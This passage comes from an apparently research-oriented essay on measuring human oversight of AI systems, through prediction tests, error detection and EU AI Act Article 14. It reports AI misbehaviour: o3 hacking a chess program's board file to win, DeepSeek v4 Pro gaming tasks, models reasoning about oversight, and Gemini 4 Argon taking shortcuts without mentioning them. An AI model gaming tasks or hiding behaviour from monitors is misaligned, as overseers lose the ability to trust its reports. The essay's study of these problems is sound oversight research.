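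This experiment also measured participants' confidence on each loan. On loans that people in an earlier test had usually judged badly, explanations lowered average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On loans that people had usually judged well, confidence fell from 69.8% to 66.2%. Explanations therefore made people better at telling hard cases from easy ones, but also caused some unnecessary doubt about the easy ones.

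Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI reasoned differently from them. Learning that an AI gives weight to something they had ignored may lead people to question their own judgement. The researchers did not control how similar people thought the AI's reasoning was to their own, so people who noticed a difference may also have been more willing to doubt themselves.

These experiments tested delegation rather than oversight of an AI's outputs, since participants could neither see nor correct the AI's prediction once they had delegated a case. Lower self-confidence is useful when the AI is more accurate than the person, but it could do harm when the person is right and needs to overrule the AI. Even with explanations, the agents would have done better to delegate every case, which would have given an average error of €113,524. Choosing the more accurate of the agent's and the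 AI's estimates each time would have reduced the error to €92,450, so the agents' estimates could still have improved the results.

### Which knowledge carries over

The two apartment studies show that people can get better at predicting a model without making better decisions, and vice versa. In the New York experiments, seeing a simple formula helped people predict the model but made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. The German estate agents made better decisions about when to use an AI without becoming better at predicting it.

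Knowledge seems to improve oversight when people can use it to identify which outputs to doubt. The warning about an apartment's unusual layout gave people a reason to doubt a particular output, even though it contained no information about how the model worked. In Bansal and colleagues' game, people who learned which objects Marvin got wrong could reject its judgement of those objects. Knowing their own limits also helps people decide whether to rely on themselves or on the AI.

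A formula or an account of how a system works is less useful by itself because people have to work out from it where the system will fail. The New York participants could have inferred that the model would overprice small apartments with many bathrooms, but they would have had to do so while estimating a price. Participants using the writing assistant could not have inferred the inserted mistakes from the video. Structural knowledge may still help when people have time to investigate, or when a system fails in a way nobody has documented. The researchers used the New York model's visible weights to find the flaw that participants missed.

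Knowing where a system fails is not enough if people don't check its output or don't have a better answer. Requiring people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's may help with both problems. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions this way. The third New York experiment used the same order, and showing people the model's weights did no detectable harm there.

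This account is based on comparing studies that differed in their systems, errors and participants, so it needs a direct test. Researchers could give three groups the same writing assistant and show each group a different video of the same length. One video would explain how to use the assistant, another how it generates text, and the third what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often. Everyone would then predict which suggestions contain mistakes and, in a separate task, write a letter with the assistant. The researchers could then check whether people who predict the assistant's mistakes more accurately also catch more of them when writing.

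## Is predicting behaviour the right target for oversight?

The New York apartment experiments showed that people can become better at predicting a model and worse at correcting it. Researchers who use prediction accuracy to judge whether transparency supports oversight therefore need to show that this metric measures something an overseer needs.

### The case for prediction

People can make and check predictions about a system's behaviour without knowing how it works inside. If a loan officer expects a system to reject applicants who have just changed jobs, a researcher can submit such an application and see what happens. This is a major advantage with large neural networks, because researchers rarely have a verified account of how they work to check other descriptions against.

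Testing predictions also guards against explanations that merely sound good. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures seemed reasonable until the men and women in the dilemma swapped places. Mayne and colleagues warn that if models' explanations were systematically unfaithful, overseers who relied on them would have only "an illusion of transparency".

Mayne and colleagues also expect prediction to remain a useful test as models improve. Many older tests of faithfulness rely on a model being misled by a hint or making a reasoning error, and then check whether its explanation reflects this. These tests cannot score a model that ignores the hints and makes no errors, but researchers can still ask people to predict its answers. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stated that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was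 faithful.

The most practical argument for targeting prediction is that overseers have to decide in advance which outputs to review, what a system may do without permission, and when a person should be on hand. For example, a company that lets an AI agent pay invoices may require a person to approve some of the payments. To choose which ones, it needs some idea of where the agent will go wrong. Noticing a mistake afterwards is enough if someone can undo it, as when the agent moves a real invoice to the junk folder, but not if the money has gone to a fraudster.

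### Predicting without knowing why

People can predict a system well for the wrong reasons, as the readers of the spam filter's misleading help page did.

Advocates of prediction can reply that knowing why a system does something also means being able to predict what it will do on different inputs, such as the plainly formatted advertisement that the help page's readers would get wrong. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation this way, as a claim about behaviour that experiments on edited prompts can test.

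This reply works only if researchers can find an input for which the competing explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose an agent has never deleted a file without permission. It may avoid doing so in all circumstances, or only when someone is likely to notice. These explanations predict different behaviour only in unmonitored sessions.

*Why do models task game* investigates a similar ambiguity. A model games a task when it gets credit without doing what the user wanted. It might do this out of crude habit, in a mistaken attempt to help, or because it could get away with it. The investigation found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended partly on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. An overseer who knew only how often the model gamed tasks could predict its gaming well until one of those beliefs changed.

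### Predicting a more capable system

People can also understand a system's aims without being able to predict its actions. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play chess as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they could not have predicted every move, but they knew that it would try to win.

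The article *Vingean uncertainty* generalises from this case. It argues that as programs become more intelligent, observers become less confident about the programs' exact actions and more confident about the outcome. It holds that people can still know something about agents smarter than themselves. If the argument is right, people who understand a system well will score poorly on tests of predicting its next move, and their scores will fall as systems improve.

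A commenter on Arbital's article *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all of its calculations on paper. This would meet Lipton's strict definition of simulatability, except for his requirement that it take a reasonable time. But the person would be running the program by hand rather than anticipating its moves, and would finish long after the game was over.

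*Vinge's Principle* concerns agents that design other agents. A designer has to approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do, so it has to base its approval on statements about all the successor's possible actions, such as "whatever it buys, it will stay within its budget". Researchers could ask human overseers for the same kind of prediction, such as whether an agent will finish the task, overspend, or open files it doesn't need, instead of asking them to name its next action.

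These predictions are easier in some settings than in others. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can still be sure of its behaviour in the wider world, because it won't reach out and upset the pieces.

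A later experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, shows that this confidence depends on what a program can do. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs, which it could do by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

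Someone who knew o3's aim would have correctly predicted that it would try to win, but might never have thought of the file. To predict how a system will pursue its aim, overseers also need to know what it can do and which of those things it won't do. If they can't predict what it won't do, they can limit what it can do, for example by denying it access to the file.

### Running the system instead

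Overseers can often run a system, so they don't need to predict what it will do. Karvonen and colleagues concede that this applies to their own test. A developer who wants to know whether renaming two parameters will stop Gemma's coding error can rename them and run the model 30 times, which gives a better answer than any predictor could.

This approach has limits. A developer can't try every input in advance, and some actions are too harmful to try out. Some questions also can't be answered by a clean experiment. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved as it did because it had noticed it was being tested but hadn't written this down. Anthropic has investigated such questions with tools that read models' internal activity, usually with caveats about how far to trust the results.

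Karvonen and colleagues therefore defend prediction as a proxy. Correctly identifying causes that experiments can confirm gives some reason to trust a tool where no experiment is possible, while failure on these easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. They acknowledge that the proxy is useful only to the extent that the causes edited prompts can test overlap with those the tools are used to find.

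An explanation may be most useful when it reveals a cause that nobody thought to test. In one investigation, a model made up a file name when calling a software tool because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". When the researchers removed the instruction, the model responded that the file was missing. A developer who didn't suspect the instruction could have run many experiments on other parts of the prompt. A prediction test doesn't measure this benefit because the question already names the edit, so the predictor only has to decide whether it changes the model's behaviour.

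Karvonen and colleagues doubt that thinking of possible causes is usually the hard part. They examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools they had tested, had pointed researchers to the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training data paired prompts translated into English with responses in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five hypotheses, repeating this ten times per model. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

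If possible causes are this easy to list, the harder task is to work out which one is right, and prediction tests measure that. But four cases are a small sample, and all of them started from behaviour that someone had already noticed. Prediction tests don't measure the separate skill of finding such behaviour by reading thousands of conversations.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a customer service agent handles 100,000 requests and in 100 of them reveals one customer's details to another. Dana predicts good behaviour every time. Eli looks for warning signs and flags 80 of the 100 failures, but he also flags 999 (1%) of the 99,900 harmless requests.

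| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 999 |
| Accuracy on all requests | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of failures and harmless requests | 50.0% | 89.5% |

Dana is more accurate on ordinary requests, although she catches no failures. Simulatability gain doesn't solve this problem, because an explanation could add at most 0.1 percentage points to her accuracy. The Brier score doesn't solve it either, because someone who gives every request a 0.1% chance of failure scores about 0.001, which is almost perfect.

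One solution is to oversample failures. On a test with 500 failures and 500 harmless requests, Dana gets 500 right. Eli gets 895 right, made up of 400 failures and 495 harmless requests. The other solution is to keep the natural mix and score detection separately, by reporting the share of failures caught and the share of harmless requests flagged. Researchers who want a single number can use balanced accuracy:

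balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of failures caught + share of harmless cases not flagged)

For Eli, this is ½ × (0.80 + 0.99) = 0.895. It matches his score on the oversampled test because both methods weight failures and harmless requests equally.

Balanced scores don't show how useful Eli's warnings would be at work. On the oversampled test, 400 of his 405 flags are correct, or 99%. On real requests, only 80 of 1,079 are correct, or 7%, so a reviewer would check about 13.5 flagged requests for each failure found. If a check always prevents the harm, following Eli's warnings is worthwhile when a failure costs more than about 13.5 times as much as a check. A study therefore needs to report the real failure rate as well as both detection rates.

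Oversampling also requires a supply of failures. If one case in 1,000 fails, a developer has to run about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and about 100,000 to collect a hundred. Developers can instead write inputs to provoke failures, but people who learn to recognise provoked failures may not recognise those that arise naturally.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 can also arise in different ways. The agent may always fail on an unusual kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the total, in which case an overseer can learn to recognise that kind. Or it may have a 0.1% chance of failing on any request. If those failures are random, even someone with a perfect mental model can't predict which requests will go wrong, only that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so. The overseer then has to check outputs or limit the damage a failure can do.

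Karvonen and colleagues' method is better suited to predictable failures. They investigated a behaviour only if it occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, because chance variation makes rarer behaviour hard to measure. A failure that always follows an unusual request could pass this filter, but one that occurs once in 1,000 responses to the same prompt almost never would. The researchers would like to study rarer behaviour, which would require more responses per prompt.

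### When the evidence changes

Researchers score people's predictions against recorded behaviour, often from tests. If a system behaves better when it detects a test, people can score perfectly and still be wrong about how it behaves in ordinary use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, reports that models reasoned more about feedback and oversight as training progressed. It calls this reasoning "metagaming". Metagaming is not harmful by itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring. Apollo Research also warns that metagaming may not remain visible to overseers in a model's written reasoning.

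One response is to run the same task with and without signs of monitoring, and ask participants to predict the system's behaviour in both cases. If the system behaves well only when watched, participants who believe this would outscore those who believe it always behaves well. But if the system recognises both versions as tests, neither will show how it behaves when it thinks it is unwatched. Researchers could use records of ordinary use instead, although failures may be too rare there to provide many test items.

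Training can also make a once-reliable signal misleading. For example, an overseer may learn that a model usually mentions in its written reasoning when it takes a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon:

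- The frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The problem had apparently grown by about a quarter, but an overseer who counted the words would conclude that it had shrunk by more than half. If shortcuts increased in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

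This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The example also shows how prediction can help. An overseer who predicted a shortcut whenever the reasoning mentioned one would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. A prediction test scored against the model's solutions would have shown that the reasoning was becoming a less reliable signal, provided someone repeated the test after training. A test scored against the reasoning alone would not have detected this decline.

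Signals can weaken even without such a penalty. OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) that as it scaled up its agents' training, they discovered more complex shortcuts that were harder to detect. An overseer who has learned to spot the shortcuts of one generation of agents may not recognise new ones in the next.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislators have had to decide what overseers should be able to do, and prediction is only part of their answer. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be in a position to:

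- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt

What each overseer needs depends on what is appropriate and proportionate. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

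The first item on the list is closest to mental model accuracy. Overseers can notice unexpected performance only if they expected something else, so they need at least a rough mental model of the system. But Article 14 does not require them to predict individual outputs, and someone who could predict every output might still fail on the other items. For example, a recruiter may know that a screening system undervalues applicants who have taken career breaks, but accept its rankings out of habit or lack the authority to change them.

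*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how hard it is to set clear standards for effective oversight. A prediction test could help assess how well the recruiter knows the system's limits. To find out whether the recruiter would act on that knowledge, an assessor could insert faulty rankings among the real ones and count how many the recruiter corrects.

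Article 14 does not apply yet. Its requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announcement lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

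### Different measures for different overseers

Researchers can also measure oversight more directly. The most suitable outcome depends on what the overseer has to do.

| Outcome | What researchers measure | Whom it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Shares of wrong and right outputs that the person flags | Users who review outputs | Noticing an error doesn't correct it |
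| Appropriate reliance | Shares of right outputs accepted and wrong outputs rejected | Users who make decisions with advice | Results also depend on how well the person knows the task |
| Finding a planted hidden behaviour | Whether the person identifies it | Auditors | Planted behaviour may be easier to find than natural behaviour |
| Successful intervention | Whether the person's action prevents or fixes the problem | Developers, and users in charge of agents | It requires realistic failures and a safe place to test them |

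Most users decide whether to act on a particular output, so appropriate reliance is usually the measure closest to what they do. As with prediction, researchers have to score right and wrong outputs separately, so that someone who accepts everything doesn't appear to do well. Successful intervention is a better measure for users who give an agent a task and leave it to work, because they need to stop it before it does something they can't undo.

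Auditors examine a system on behalf of someone else, often without knowing what kind of problem to look for. An auditing game tests how well they can do this. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, objective or piece of knowledge, then ask an auditor, either a person or an AI agent, to find it. The researchers can mark the answer because they know what they planted. Unlike a predictor, the auditor doesn't start with a list of possible causes. Researchers can also measure how much a tool helps by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't.

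Success in these games may not carry over to problems that arise naturally. For example, the kinds of tools that helped auditors find planted secrets did not help Karvonen and colleagues' predictors predict natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that the games' results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model. Researchers could make the games more realistic by planting behaviour in several ways. They could also include models with nothing planted, so that an auditor who always reports a problem does not get a perfect score.

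Developers can usually run and change the system, so they use predictions mainly to choose which experiments to try. The outcome that matters to them is whether a fix works. In the invented file name case, removing the instruction let the model report the missing file. But the developer may have included the instruction because other software needed replies without extra text. A full test would check that the model no longer invents file names and that the other software still works.

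Prediction remains useful alongside these measures because it can help explain why oversight failed. Suppose an AI system recommends a wrong dose and a nurse accepts it. If she had not expected the system to make mistakes with that kind of patient, better information about its weaknesses might help. If she had expected them and accepted the dose anyway, the cause is more likely to be time pressure, a lack of authority, or not knowing the right dose herself. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they ask the same people to predict the system's errors and to oversee its outputs.
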